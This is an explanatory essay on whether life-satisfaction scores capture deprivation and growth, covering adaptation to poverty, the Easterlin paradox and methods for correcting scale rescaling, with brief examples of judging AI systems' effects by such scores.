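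The best-known example of people under restriction reporting few complaints comes from a health survey in Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine began. Widows reported far less ill health than widowers did (Lal and Seal, 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the contrast famous because widows in rural Bengal were among the people with the least food, care and freedom, so one would expect their health to be worse.

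The survey asked the widows about their health, not how satisfied they were with their lives, so the result bears on satisfaction scores only by analogy. The analogy is useful because a doctor can check a report of good health, which nobody can do for a rating of someone's life. If a widow with anaemia says she is well, we know that her report is wrong.

But we can't tell from the reports alone how ill the widows were. Women usually married older men, so the widows may have been younger than the widowers and therefore healthier. Some may have felt ill but thought it improper to complain to an official visitor. Others may have been tired and underfed for so long that they no longer thought of it as illness. Only the last possibility involves a lowered standard, and we would need independent evidence of the widows' health to support it.

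Women in poor places don't always report fewer problems than men. Venkatesh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Life satisfaction and subjective well-being in urban slums of Gorakhpur, India*, surveyed 406 adults in eight slums in 2023 and 2024. Married women averaged 23.75 out of 35 on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, compared with 27.30 for married men. One would expect this gap if women had less freedom or a smaller share of the household's possessions, but the study didn't test either explanation.

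Both averages are well above the neutral point of 20, and the average for the whole sample was 25.31, which is high for people in crowded settlements with poor sanitation. But the researchers included only people with an Android phone, so that they could contact them again, and this requirement probably excluded many of the poorest residents. Answers to the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" were also the least consistent with answers to the other four statements. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that questions about imagined alternatives may not suit people who have had little control over their lives.

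### Falling into poverty in Germany

The Calcutta and Gorakhpur studies interviewed each person only once. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) followed almost 54,000 people in the German panel between 1985 and 2012, and compared each person's satisfaction in poverty with their satisfaction at other times. It counted people as poor if their household income, divided by the square root of household size, was below 60% of the national median. This is a relative definition, and almost everyone it covers is much richer than a pavement dweller in Calcutta.

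They estimated the effect of poverty on the 0 to 10 scale as

change in life satisfaction = −0.138·P − 0.429·D,

where P is 1 for a poor person and 0 otherwise, and D is the share by which the person's income falls short of the poverty line. Someone just below the line is 0.138 points less satisfied than when they are not poor. For someone with half of that income, D is 0.5 and the loss is 0.138 + 0.5 × 0.429 = 0.352 points, about as much as after separating from a partner.

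To test for adaptation, they sorted 8,115 spells of poverty by how long each had lasted, as the earlier German study did with unemployment. Poverty lowered life satisfaction by about 0.2 to 0.3 points however long it had lasted, and for men the drop was significantly larger in some later years than in the first. Women recovered a little after five years, but fewer than 300 of their roughly 4,600 spells lasted that long, and the recovery came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor.

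The pattern was the same when Clark and colleagues allowed for the depth of poverty, which they did because people might have adapted to being poor while also becoming poorer, hiding the adaptation. Unemployment didn't explain the pattern either. Fewer than 10% of the spells of poverty began with the loss of a job, and people who became poor in this way recovered more than the others, probably because many found work while their household stayed poor. The result also held when the researchers left out short spells, in case people who escaped poverty quickly were different from those who didn't.

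Di Tella and colleagues (2010) had used the same panel and found that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. The two results are compatible, because most changes in income don't make anyone poor. Clark and colleagues also looked at people whose income fell without taking them below the poverty line. These people were less satisfied too, and didn't seem to adapt while their income stayed down, but the effect was about half as large as that of poverty.

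This is strong evidence that people who fall into poverty don't get used to it within about five years, but much weaker evidence about people who have always been poor. The test of adaptation excludes anyone already poor when first interviewed, because the researchers couldn't tell how long the poverty had lasted. This leaves out the people Sen was most concerned about, those who have cut their desires down to what seems realistic. Clark and colleagues also split the sample by father's education and found that people with less educated fathers adapted no more than the rest. This is only a partial check, because growing up in a modest German home is very different from growing up living on a pavement.

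The effect is also small. A person who normally answers 7 would answer about 6.7 or 6.8 while poor. This is partly because the equation holds employment and marital status constant, so it leaves out the unhappiness of losing a job or partner. But if HM Treasury valued five years of German poverty by its effect on satisfaction, at a quarter of a point a year, the loss would be 1.25 WELLBYs, or about £16,000, so this method can give a hardship little weight even when people don't adapt to it.

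### How much deprivation the scores show

The low average life satisfaction in the poorest countries is the best evidence that people who have been poor all their lives do not fully adapt. Biswas-Diener and Diener infer from it that extreme poverty is hard to get used to even in the long run. Poor countries differ from rich ones in many other ways, but the gap in satisfaction would be hard to explain if people simply adapted to whatever they had. The Calcutta interviews are also consistent with this, since the people interviewed there were much less satisfied than the students.

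The claim that satisfaction stays stable under deprivation is mostly wrong if it means that poverty has no effect on satisfaction. There is better evidence that very poor people often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, and sometimes higher than people with much more money. Low standards may be part of the reason, but so may close families, and these studies don't show how much each contributes. None of them sampled prisoners or people without basic legal rights, so they provide no evidence about those groups.

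The scores are therefore more useful for following the same people over time than for deciding who is worst off. If an AI system pushed thousands of German households into poverty, a large panel survey would probably show their satisfaction fall and stay lower for years. But a developer who used satisfaction scores to decide whom to help first would choose the homeless people in Fresno over those in Calcutta, even though those in Calcutta had $24 a month.

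## Why average satisfaction stays flat while incomes grow

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin found no rise in satisfaction as the United States got richer, even though people in the poorest countries rate their lives much lower than people in rich ones. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defines it as the finding that richer people and countries are happier than poorer ones at any one time, but countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run don't gain happiness any faster. "Happiness" here covers answers to both the life satisfaction question and the Cantril ladder, and a country's income means its GDP per person, adjusted for inflation.

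Most countries with long records have become somewhat more satisfied, although people often take the second half of the paradox to mean that satisfaction never rises. As the Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* explains, the paradox is that the gains don't seem to be larger where growth is faster. It would still hold if every country gained half a point, including those with stagnant economies.

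### Easterlin's surveys

Easterlin (1974), in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?*, drew on 30 surveys from 19 countries. In every survey, the highest-status group was happier on average than the lowest-status group. In the United States in December 1970, 56% of people with incomes of at least $15,000 said they were very happy, compared with 29% of those with incomes under $3,000.

Differences between countries looked much smaller than differences within them. In 13 countries, the top group scored on average 1.8 points higher on the Cantril ladder than the bottom group. But ten of the 14 national averages lay within 1.1 points of one another, even though income per person in those ten countries differed about tenfold. Easterlin therefore doubted that richer countries were clearly happier. Later surveys covering many more countries have shown that they are, and the modern version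 of the paradox includes this finding.

Easterlin had data over time for only one country, the United States. The share of Americans who called themselves very happy rose from 39% in 1946 to 53% in 1956, then fell to 43% by 1970, leaving little net change. A researcher with only the first ten years of data would have concluded that happiness rises with income, and one with only the later years would have concluded the opposite. Because the pollsters changed the lowest answer from "not very happy" to "not happy" during this period, Easterlin relied on the "very happy" answers. He found a similar fall after 1957 in another organisation's polls. Even so, one country's answers to a question with three options are weak evidence for a general law, and the case for the paradox now depends on later data.

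### A country whose income triples

Comparing people with different incomes gives one estimate of how much growth should raise satisfaction. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) analysed 1.5 million answers to the Cantril ladder question, collected in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Among people in the same country who were alike in age, sex, education, health, employment and marital status, each extra unit of the natural logarithm of household income went with a ladder score about 0.4 points higher. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage increases count equally, so doubling income goes with a score about 0.3 points higher for both a cleaner and a surgeon.

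If the same slope applied to a country over time, a tripling of income would raise its average by

0.4 × ln 3 = 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.44 points.

Comparing countries instead of individuals gives a larger prediction. The slope between national averages is about 0.75 when nothing else is held constant, which implies a rise of 0.82 points.

Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in an earlier paper also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, list long-run trends for 67 countries, using the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. These surveys measure life satisfaction from 1 to 10, a scale with nine steps instead of ten, so the predicted 0.44 becomes 0.40. The table applies the slope between individuals to five countries and compares the result with each country's trend over the whole period.

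| Country and years | Income multiplied by | Predicted change | Change according to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1981–2008 | 3.5 | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Chile, 1990–2018 | 3.3 | +0.43 | −0.25 |
| Poland, 1989–2017 | 3.1 | +0.41 | +1.01 |
| China, 1990–2018 | 5.4 | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| South Korea, 1982–2018 | 7.4 | +0.72 | +0.97 |

A single country can't test the paradox, which is about whether faster-growing countries gain more satisfaction than slower ones. Picking Ireland and Chile would suggest that growth is useless, while picking Poland and South Korea would suggest the opposite. Each case also has complications. The Irish trend is based on four surveys, the last taken in 2008, when the financial crisis had already begun, and GDP includes company profits that may never reach Irish households. Poland grew richer while it was leaving communism, and its people may have valued the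 political change as much as the money.

### Neighbours, hopes and side effects

The main explanations of the paradox are either that people's standards rose as their circumstances improved, or that some of their circumstances got worse while their incomes grew. Both depend on a score of 7 meaning the same to people in 2018 as it did in 1990.

Easterlin favoured comparison with other people, and borrowed a formula from the economist James Duesenberry:

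U(i) = C(i) ÷ Σ a(i,j)·C(j).

In this model, a person's satisfaction depends on the ratio of her own spending to the average spending in her country, weighted by how much each other person's spending matters to her. Suppose a woman spends $30,000 a year in a country where the average is $20,000, and she gives everyone equal weight. Her ratio is 1.5. If only her spending doubles, the ratio rises to almost exactly 3, but if everybody's doubles, it stays at 1.5. On this view, the rich are always happier than the poor, but growth that everyone shares makes nobody happier. Easterlin and O'Connor compare this with height, since a man of 5 feet 9 inches is likely to seem tall in India but not in the United States.

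People may also get used to what they have and want more. Easterlin quotes interviews from around 1960 in which an Indian farm labourer earning about $10 a month hoped for a son, some land, a house and a cow. An American lawyer who had just bought a new home hoped for family trips, music lessons for the children and membership of a country club. In one survey in Taiwan, only 20% of people said their financial position had improved over the previous five years, although average real income had risen by about 40%. Rising aspirations could explain this result, but so could unequal growth, because average income can rise by 40% while most people gain much less.

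These two explanations differ on what happens to someone who gets richer while others don't. If only comparison matters, that person should stay more satisfied, but if aspirations rise with income, the gain should fade. When Oparina and colleagues followed the same people over time in Britain, Australia and Germany, satisfaction rose with income only a quarter to a half as steeply as it did in comparisons between different people. This fits rising aspirations, as does the earlier German finding that people adapt to most changes in income within four years. But the slope would also be shallower if cheerful people tend to earn more, or if people misreport their incomes.

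Comparison with fellow citizens can't be the full explanation, because it implies that rich countries should be no happier than poor ones. In Oparina and colleagues' data, average ladder scores range from 4.5 in low-income countries to 6.7 in high-income countries. Easterlin's answer, which O'Connor sets out, was that the countries of north-western Europe industrialised first and were also the first to adopt policies on employment, worker protection and the social safety net. According to this hypothesis, people became happier because of the policies, not because of the higher incomes that accompanied them.

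Oparina and colleagues found that, among high-income countries, the slope between average income and average life satisfaction falls from 1.14 to 0.22, and is no longer statistically significant, when they hold constant social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. But if growth pays for hospitals, holding health constant removes part of growth's benefit. Oparina and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data can't show whether good institutions raised income or resulted from it.

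Comparison with others also doesn't easily explain why satisfaction drops in recessions, when everyone's income falls together and nobody's relative position gets worse. Easterlin and O'Connor suggest that people then compare their income with its earlier peak instead of with other people's, because they still have the mortgages they took out when they earned more. This is plausible, but the explanation is harder to disprove if people's standard of comparison changes with the economy.

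Growth may also have made people happier while other changes cancelled the gain. Easterlin and others pointed to traffic, pollution, worse food and weaker ties between people. The clearest case is China in the 1990s, where incomes soared but satisfaction fell as unemployment rose and the social safety net broke down. Satisfaction recovered after the government reduced unemployment and strengthened the safety net. O'Connor describes a theory of "defensive growth", in which people respond to such losses by working and buying more. A family that no longer trusts its neighbours may pay for an alarm and a private school, and both purchases add to GDP. Research that O'Connor reviews partly supports this account, since it finds that satisfaction is more likely to rise with growth where income inequality is stable or falling and social ties do not weaken.

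### How the choice of data changes the answer

The best-known challenge to the paradox is *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), by the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers. They found that people in richer countries report more wellbeing, that there is no income beyond which the benefit stops, and that economic growth was associated with rising happiness within countries. They concluded that absolute income clearly matters and that comparison with others matters less.

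Easterlin and O'Connor reply that the critics studied too short a period. Income and satisfaction fall together in a recession and recover together afterwards, so a ten-year series may capture little more than one recovery. Stevenson and Wolfers, in a later version of their work written with Daniel Sacks, used the first four rounds of the World Values Survey although a fifth was available, so most countries had only about a decade of data. They also split European series, some of them 30 years or longer, into ten-year pieces.

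The former communist countries raise a similar problem. Their economies collapsed around 1990, and satisfaction probably collapsed too, but in 13 of them, including Slovenia, the surveys began too late to record most of the fall. Satisfaction in these 13 countries then rose by an average of 0.092 points a year, compared with 0.002 in developed countries. Easterlin and O'Connor consider this a recovery rather than a long-run trend, and leave the 13 countries out of their main test. They point out that, within this group, the countries whose economies grew faster did not gain satisfaction faster.

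Their test has two steps. They estimate each country's long-run trend in satisfaction and in income, and then fit the equation

h(j) = a + b·g(j) + e(j).

Here h(j) is the yearly change in satisfaction in country j, g(j) is its yearly growth in per cent, a is the trend in a country with no growth, and e(j) is again the unexplained part. If the paradox holds, b is close to zero. Multiplying b by 100 converts it approximately to points per unit of log income, so it can be compared with the slopes of 0.4 between individuals and 0.75 between countries. The table shows Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates after this conversion. The margins are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

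| Data | Countries | Points per unit of log income | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values surveys, without the 13 former communist countries | 54 | 0.1 | ±0.4 |
| Values surveys, all countries | 67 | 0.5 | ±0.6 |
| Gallup, at least 12 years, without former communist countries | 96 | 0.2 | ±0.6 |
| Gallup, at least 12 years, all countries | 123 | 0.6 | ±0.6 |
| Gallup, at least 10 years, without former communist countries | 104 | 0.5 | ±0.6 |
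| Gallup, at least 10 years, all countries | 132 | 0.7 | ±0.6 |

Adding 13 countries raises the first estimate from 0.1 to 0.5. Lowering the minimum series length from twelve years to ten raises the Gallup estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, even without the former communist countries. Easterlin and O'Connor have good reasons for their choices, but the result depends on those choices.

Their preferred estimate is also weaker evidence against growth than it sounds. They calculate that an extra percentage point of growth would take 1,000 years to raise satisfaction by one point. But even at the slope between individuals it would take 250 years, because one point of satisfaction is a large gain to expect from one percentage point of growth. O'Connor likewise cites the largest estimate, which implies about 100 years, as evidence that growth matters little, but that estimate corresponds to a slope of about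 1, which is steeper than the slope between rich and poor countries at any one time.

The margin of error on the first estimate runs from about −0.3 to 0.5. Growth therefore probably doesn't raise satisfaction as much as the gap between rich and poor countries suggests, at least in those 54 countries. But it could still help a country about as much as a higher income helps an individual, so "no clear relationship" describes the evidence better than "no relationship".

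Both papers from 2026 conclude that growth has no clear effect on satisfaction in rich countries, but they disagree about poor ones. O'Connor rejects the popular idea that growth makes people happier until they reach some comfortable income. By O'Connor's figures, Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average satisfaction fell. In India, income more than doubled between 2006 and 2018, while the trend that Easterlin and O'Connor report shows the average on the Cantril ladder falling by about 1.3 points.

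Oparina and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for poor countries by following each country from year to year between 2009 and 2019. They estimate a slope of about 0.6 for the whole world and 0.9 for low-income countries, both statistically significant. Their estimate for high-income countries is 1.2, with a margin of about ±1.5, so it is not significant. They acknowledge that this result is compatible with either a large benefit from growth or none.

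O'Connor objects that year-to-year data mostly reflect short-run movements. The objection has some force here, because the data begin just after the financial crisis and many countries spent the period recovering. Oparina and colleagues tried to account for the recovery by holding unemployment constant, which barely changed the worldwide estimate. Still, eleven years are too few to show whether a gain lasts, so their result is good evidence that growth helps poor countries in the short run but weaker evidence that it helps them permanently.

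The wording and order of survey questions also affect the results. Oparina and colleagues used the Cantril ladder, which may make people think more about wealth and power than a satisfaction question does, and so strengthen the link with income. In some rounds of the values surveys, interviewers asked about people's finances just before asking about their lives, which tends to lower the answers. In others, the top of the scale was "completely satisfied" instead of "satisfied", which makes some people less willing to choose it. When Easterlin and O'Connor adjust for such changes, the fall in American satisfaction between 1981 and 2017 shrinks from about 0.5 points to 0.1, but their overall result stays much the same.

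Japan shows how hard it is to repair a survey series after its question changes. Easterlin and O'Connor cite 1958 to 1987 as a period when the Japanese became far richer but no happier, but the survey's answer options changed in 1964. Stevenson and Wolfers allowed for each change of wording up to 2007, and for unemployment, and found that satisfaction rose with income, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Stevenson & Wolfers (2008)*. Allowing for each wording separately means comparing only the years in which people answered the same question. This in effect cuts their half-century series into shorter ones, so the complaint about short periods may still apply.

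### What a flat average can hide

A flat average is accurate if pollution and insecurity cancelled the benefits of growth. If people's standards rose, the average leaves out a real improvement. One of the Indian women interviewed around 1960 wanted a water tap and electricity in her house. Her granddaughter may have both and still give her life the same rating, because all her neighbours have them too. That rating may accurately describe how she feels, but it doesn't show that the tap made no difference. The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argue that rescaling, in which people change what the points on the scale mean to them, also hides some real gains.

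A flat average can also hide changes in individual ratings. Clark, Flèche and Senik (2012) found in *The Great Happiness Moderation* that happiness became more equal in most countries whose economies grew over the previous forty years, with fewer people at the very bottom and the very top. Suppose half a population moves from 4 to 6 and the other half from 8 to 6. The average stays at 6, but the share of people at 4 or below, which statistical offices already publish, falls from half to zero.

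Satisfaction scores used to judge AI can therefore miss improvements as well as losses. If AI systems made medical advice cheaper and better for everyone, and average satisfaction stayed at 7 for twenty years, that would not show that the systems had achieved nothing.

Comparison with others can mislead in a trial too, but there it can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose researchers give an AI assistant to half of a group of freelancers, and it raises their incomes by 20%. The slope between individuals predicts that their life satisfaction will rise by 0.4 × ln 1.2, or about 0.07 points. Some of that gain may come from earning more than the freelancers who didn't get the assistant, and that part would disappear once everyone had one.

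## Feeling better, expecting less, or using the scale differently

Suppose a roofer who rates his life 7 injures his back and can no longer climb a ladder. His score drops to 5, and two years later it is 7 again. He may feel as good as he did before the injury. He may feel no better than he did just after it, but expect less, because he now compares himself with other patients at the pain clinic. Or he may still think as badly of his life as he did just after the injury, but now call that a 7 instead of a 5.

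We can write the score as a formula that keeps these possibilities apart:

score = (u − s − k) ÷ d.

The underlying state u is how good he feels from day to day. The standard s is how much more he expects of life than he did at the first interview, and is negative if he expects less. The variables k and d describe how he uses the scale, where k is how far he has moved the whole scale up and d is the width of each step divided by its width at the first interview. At that interview, s and k are 0 and d is 1, so the score equals u. In the table, d stays at 1.

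| | Underlying state u | Standard s | Shift of the scale k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Just after it | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Two years later, if he feels better | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Two years later, if he expects less | 5 | −2 | 0 | 7 |
| Two years later, if he uses the scale differently | 5 | 0 | −2 | 7 |

The roofer's scores would be 7, 5 and 7 whether he feels better, expects less or uses the scale differently, so interviewing a thousand more roofers wouldn't show which is true. If he expects less, he would tell a friend that life has turned out all right, but if he has only changed how he uses the scale, he would say that life is as bad as it was in the month after the fall. The causes also mix in practice, since a man who stops comparing himself with his old workmates may sleep better and feel more cheerful. To separate them, researchers need another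 kind of information, and each kind requires its own assumptions.

### Asking people how they feel right now

Asking people about their mood at random moments leaves them less room to compare their life with the one they had planned. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, did this with 49 people whose kidneys had failed and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. The patients spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that cleaned their blood, and had done so for an average of 3.3 years. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random moment in every 90 minutes (every two hours for a few of them). At each beep, they rated how pleasant their mood had been just before, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

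| Average mood, −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in measured mood was not statistically significant, and the study had a good chance of detecting any gap of 0.23 or more. Overall life satisfaction was also similar, at 1.1 for the patients and 1.3 for the healthy group on a scale from −3 to 3. This is good evidence that the patients really felt well most of the time. But only about a third of the eligible patients took part, though those who declined reported a similar mood on a questionnaire, and nobody had measured the patients' moods before they fell ill.

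Mood questions also use a scale, and Riis and colleagues acknowledge that a patient might call a feeling "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call the same feeling "slightly pleasant". They doubt it, because in their earlier work patients and healthy people disagreed even more about an illness when the scale had clearly defined steps. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) later tested whether patients with lung disease or diabetes used the scale differently in *Are they really that happy*, and concluded that this did not explain the ratings.

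The patients thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, while healthy people averaged 0.83. Riis and colleagues infer that the patients didn't realise how well they had adapted, but rescaling would produce the same numbers. If patients rated the same mood a third of a point higher than healthy people did, they would rate a healthy person's 0.83 as 1.16, and their own 0.70 would be only 0.37 on a healthy person's scale. Even then, the healthy group's guess of −0.38 for the patients would be far too low.

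Mark Fabian, a wellbeing researcher at the University of Warwick, considers mood measures more robust than satisfaction scores but doesn't equate mood with wellbeing. People put up with the strain of the gym, for example, because it fits the life they want.

### Response shift

Health researchers have studied these problems for decades under the name "response shift". *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces the idea to work on educational measurement by G. S. Howard and colleagues in the 1970s. A trainee teacher might rate her teaching 7 before a course, learn what good teaching looks like, and rate it 6 afterwards even though she has improved. Howard's remedy, the "then-test", is to ask her after the course to rate her earlier teaching again. If she now gives it a 4, she has improved by 2 points on her new scale.

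The usual definition of response shift comes from Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz in 1999, and *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* sets out its three parts. In recalibration, a person's internal standard of measurement changes, so a 7 means something else. In reprioritisation, some parts of life come to matter more than others. In reconceptualisation, the person redefines what a good quality of life is.

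Only recalibration changes how someone uses the scale. If the roofer comes to care more about his daughters and less about his trade, he may now have more of what he cares about, and his higher score would be accurate. Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, wanted to drop the term because it groups measurement errors with real causes of better quality of life. Blome and Augustin, in *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing*, instead treat all three parts of response shift as potential biases. A clinic that followed Blome and Augustin would try to remove the effect of the roofer's new priorities from his score, while one that followed Ubel and colleagues could count that effect as part of his recovery.

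Interviews with patients don't settle whether they feel better, expect less, or use the scale differently. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, found that researchers inferred a response shift in all 14. The signs of recalibration included patients comparing themselves with people in poorer health, but this comparison could just as easily reflect a lower standard as a new use of the scale. The roofer who thinks of the men at the pain clinic may now expect less and so be truly more satisfied.

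Statistical methods have a similar difficulty. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes some that compare patients' scores with the scores a model predicts for them, and treat a change in the gap as a response shift. The change could also come from anything the model leaves out, such as a new friend. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that self-reports can't be checked against an external standard, because each respondent is their own standard.

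### Giving everyone the same thing to rate

Another method holds constant what people rate. In an anchoring vignette, the researcher describes an invented person, say a woman of 45 with arthritis, a steady job and a happy marriage, and asks respondents to rate her life. If the roofer gave her a 5 before his injury and gives her a 7 now, his scale seems to have moved by 2 points, and the researcher can subtract those 2 points from his current rating of his own life.

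Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, reports that studies using vignettes typically find modest rescaling. The method assumes that people rate themselves and the invented woman on the same scale, and that her life looks the same to everyone. The second assumption is doubtful for the roofer, who may now rate her higher because living with pain has taught him that it is more bearable than he thought.

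Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, propose calibration questions to adjust for differences in how people use scales. Some can be about simple things unrelated to people's hopes, such as the brightness of a light. The answers can show that someone tends to choose high numbers, but probably not that the person has a new idea of the best possible life, which is the change most likely to follow an injury. Few older surveys included calibration questions, so this method can't correct the long records behind the Easterlin paradox.

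### Asking people to remember

Some old surveys did ask people how satisfied they had been in the past. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness*, use those answers to estimate how the scale has changed. They combine the underlying state and the standard into one quantity h, latent satisfaction, which is how satisfied people really are before they choose a number. The score they give at time t is then

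LS(t) = (h(t) − k(t)) ÷ d(t).

When people rate their past, the method assumes that they remember how satisfied they were but express it on today's scale:

RLS(t, t−1) = (h(t−1) − k(t)) ÷ d(t).

The difference between how people rated their lives at the time and how they rate that time later therefore measures how far the scale has moved. One comparison isn't enough to estimate both the shift in the scale (k) and the size of its steps (d), so Prati and Senik calculate two versions. They first assume that the whole scale shifts and the steps keep their size (d = 1), then that the bottom stays fixed and the steps stretch (k = 0).

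For the United States, they combined Hadley Cantril's original 1959 interviews with later Gallup polls up to 2008. Each survey asked people which step of the ladder they stood on now and which they had stood on five years earlier. In 1959–63, Americans rated their current position at 6.59 on average. In 1964–68, they rated their current position at 6.81 but recalled their position five years earlier as only 5.92.

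Poor memory may explain part of that gap. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik interviewed over 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that nobody's scale changes much in that time. People remembered their earlier position as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. Adding this to 5.92 gives 6.04, so Americans now gave 6.04 to a life they had once rated 6.59. If the scale shifted, it moved up by 0.55, and the corrected score for 1964–68 is 6.81 + 0.55 = 7.36. If it stretched, each step grew by a factor of 6.59 ÷ 6.04 = 1.09, and the corrected score is 7.43. Prati and Senik repeat this for every five-year period and add up the shifts or multiply the stretches.

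| United States | 1959–63 | 1979–83 | 2004–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 6.59 | 6.57 | 7.11 |
| Corrected, if the scale shifted | 6.59 | 9.63 | 12.68 |
| Corrected, if the scale stretched | 6.59 | 10.75 | 17.21 |
| Income per person, after inflation | $18,562 | $29,939 | $50,770 |

On this reading, American satisfaction roughly doubled or more, and economic growth did raise it. But the corrected scores are hard to take literally, because a score above 10 would mean that the average American in 2008 was more satisfied than people in 1959 thought anyone could be.

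Prati and Senik don't claim that this happened. The corrected series depends on the assumption that people's standards never affect how satisfied they really are, and the reported series depends on the assumption that people never change how they use the scale. Prati and Senik call both assumptions implausibly extreme and think the truth probably lies in between.

The data also can't show where in between the answer lies. Easterlin suggested that people who are asked about their past satisfaction recall their old income rather than a feeling, and judge that income by what they want now. Someone who was perfectly content with a small flat in 1959 might say five years later that life there had been a 5, because a small flat would no longer satisfy her. Her answer would produce the same gap without any rescaling.

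### Lockdown, war and parenthood

The method can also lower a score. In Germany, average life satisfaction in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, was 7.69, slightly higher than in the three years before. When members of the same panel looked back in 2022, they rated 2020 at 6.58 and 2019 at 7.17. Prati and Senik conclude that satisfaction really fell in 2020, but that the fall didn't show in the original scores because people had come to expect less of a good life. But the corrected German figures are these remembered ratings plus 0.12, so they depend entirely on what people remembered in 2022. Some may have rated 2020 by its reputation as the year of the lockdowns rather than by how satisfied they had been.

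The French data are better in this respect, because interviewers asked about the previous year during the pandemic. But in December 2020 the French rated both their current lives and their lives a year earlier at 6.72. The corrected series falls by about 0.1 that year only because Prati and Senik add 0.12 to the remembered score.

The result for Ukraine is much larger. Ukrainians averaged 4.66 on the ladder in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, during the Russian invasion. But in 2023 they rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56, almost two points above the 2018 average. The corrected score for 2023 is 2.66 if the scale shifted and 3.26 if the steps shrank. No plausible adjustment for ordinary forgetting would remove a gap that large. However, people in a war may remember peace as better than it was. The two surveys also interviewed different people, and millions of Ukrainians left the country between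 them.

Prati and Senik offer a similar explanation for why parents don't report being happier. In German data from the 1980s, life satisfaction fell by 0.15 points in the year of a birth. After correction for changes in how people used the scale, it rose by 0.20 if the scale stretched, and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 if it shifted. New parents tended to say that life was better than a year ago while giving it a lower number. But parents have a strong motive to believe that life has improved. The result also weakens, and may even reverse, if the memory error is larger than 0.12.

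### Whether memory can be trusted

Small errors of memory matter because they add up across the nine links in the American series. In the version where the scale shifts, the gaps between what people reported and what they later remembered total 6.66 points before any allowance for memory error. Each extra 0.1 points of memory error lowers the final score by 0.9 points, so an error of about 0.74 would remove the correction. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6 and still found a rise, but at 0.6 the rise since 1959 shrinks from 6.1 points to about 1.8.

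The figure of 0.12 may not hold for memories of five years ago. Prati and Senik argue that memory gets less precise with time but not more biased. They asked 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes from one and two years earlier, and found the same average error for both. But people can look up their old income on a payslip, and two years is much shorter than five. The two-week test may also understate the error, because some respondents may remember the number they first gave. The error was about 0.45 in a similar two-week test in South Africa.

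The biggest problem is that biased memory would produce the same patterns that the 2026 paper attributes to rescaling. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Prati and Senik, used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that people's memory errors depend on how they feel now. Happy people remember their lives as having improved more than they did, and unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs got worse. Most Americans in the long series were fairly satisfied, so this bias alone would make the past look worse and create an apparent rise. Among Ukrainians at war, it would make the past look better and create an apparent fall.

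Prati and Senik have some evidence that the corrected scores contain real information. In a British panel of 990 people, events such as a new job or a debt paid off explained about 3% of the changes in reported satisfaction and 10% to 11% of the changes in corrected satisfaction. The corrected changes also correlated more strongly with people's direct answers about whether they were more satisfied than a year ago (0.53 to 0.60, against 0.34).

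Some of this improvement would appear without any rescaling. The corrected change compares two answers from the same interview, so it avoids the random differences between interviews a year apart. Someone who has just paid off a debt may also assume that last year was worse. In the German data, correcting for a stretched scale shrinks the effect of bereavement from −0.60 to −0.04. An estimate of almost no harm from bereavement is probably wrong, although correcting for a shifted scale instead gives −0.80.

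People notice their own scales moving. Of 1,627 Americans in Prati and Senik's online panel, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years before, 20% said it was lower, and 38% said it hadn't changed. This is better evidence that rescaling happens than of how large it is. Rescaling also doesn't necessarily invalidate every finding. According to Harrison, when the economist Caspar Kaiser used memories to correct for it in 2022, most of the estimated effects of people's circumstances stayed the same size.

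### Shrinking life events

Harrison avoids memory altogether. If the steps of a scale grow wider, the same event should move people across fewer of them, just as a table measures less on a stretched ruler. Suppose that losing a job always lowers latent satisfaction by the same amount. If the measured drop halves between two periods, then each step must have doubled in size:

stretch d = effect in the first period ÷ effect in the later period.

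Harrison applied this to about 650,000 yearly answers in the German panel from 1991 to 2022. He started with 13 kinds of event and kept the five that had data from the beginning and a clear effect in nearly every period: losing a job, the death of a partner, separation, a new relationship and moving in together. On average their effects fell by about 35%, which implies that each step on the scale became 1.54 times as wide (1 ÷ 0.65). A score of 7.4 in recent years would then be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

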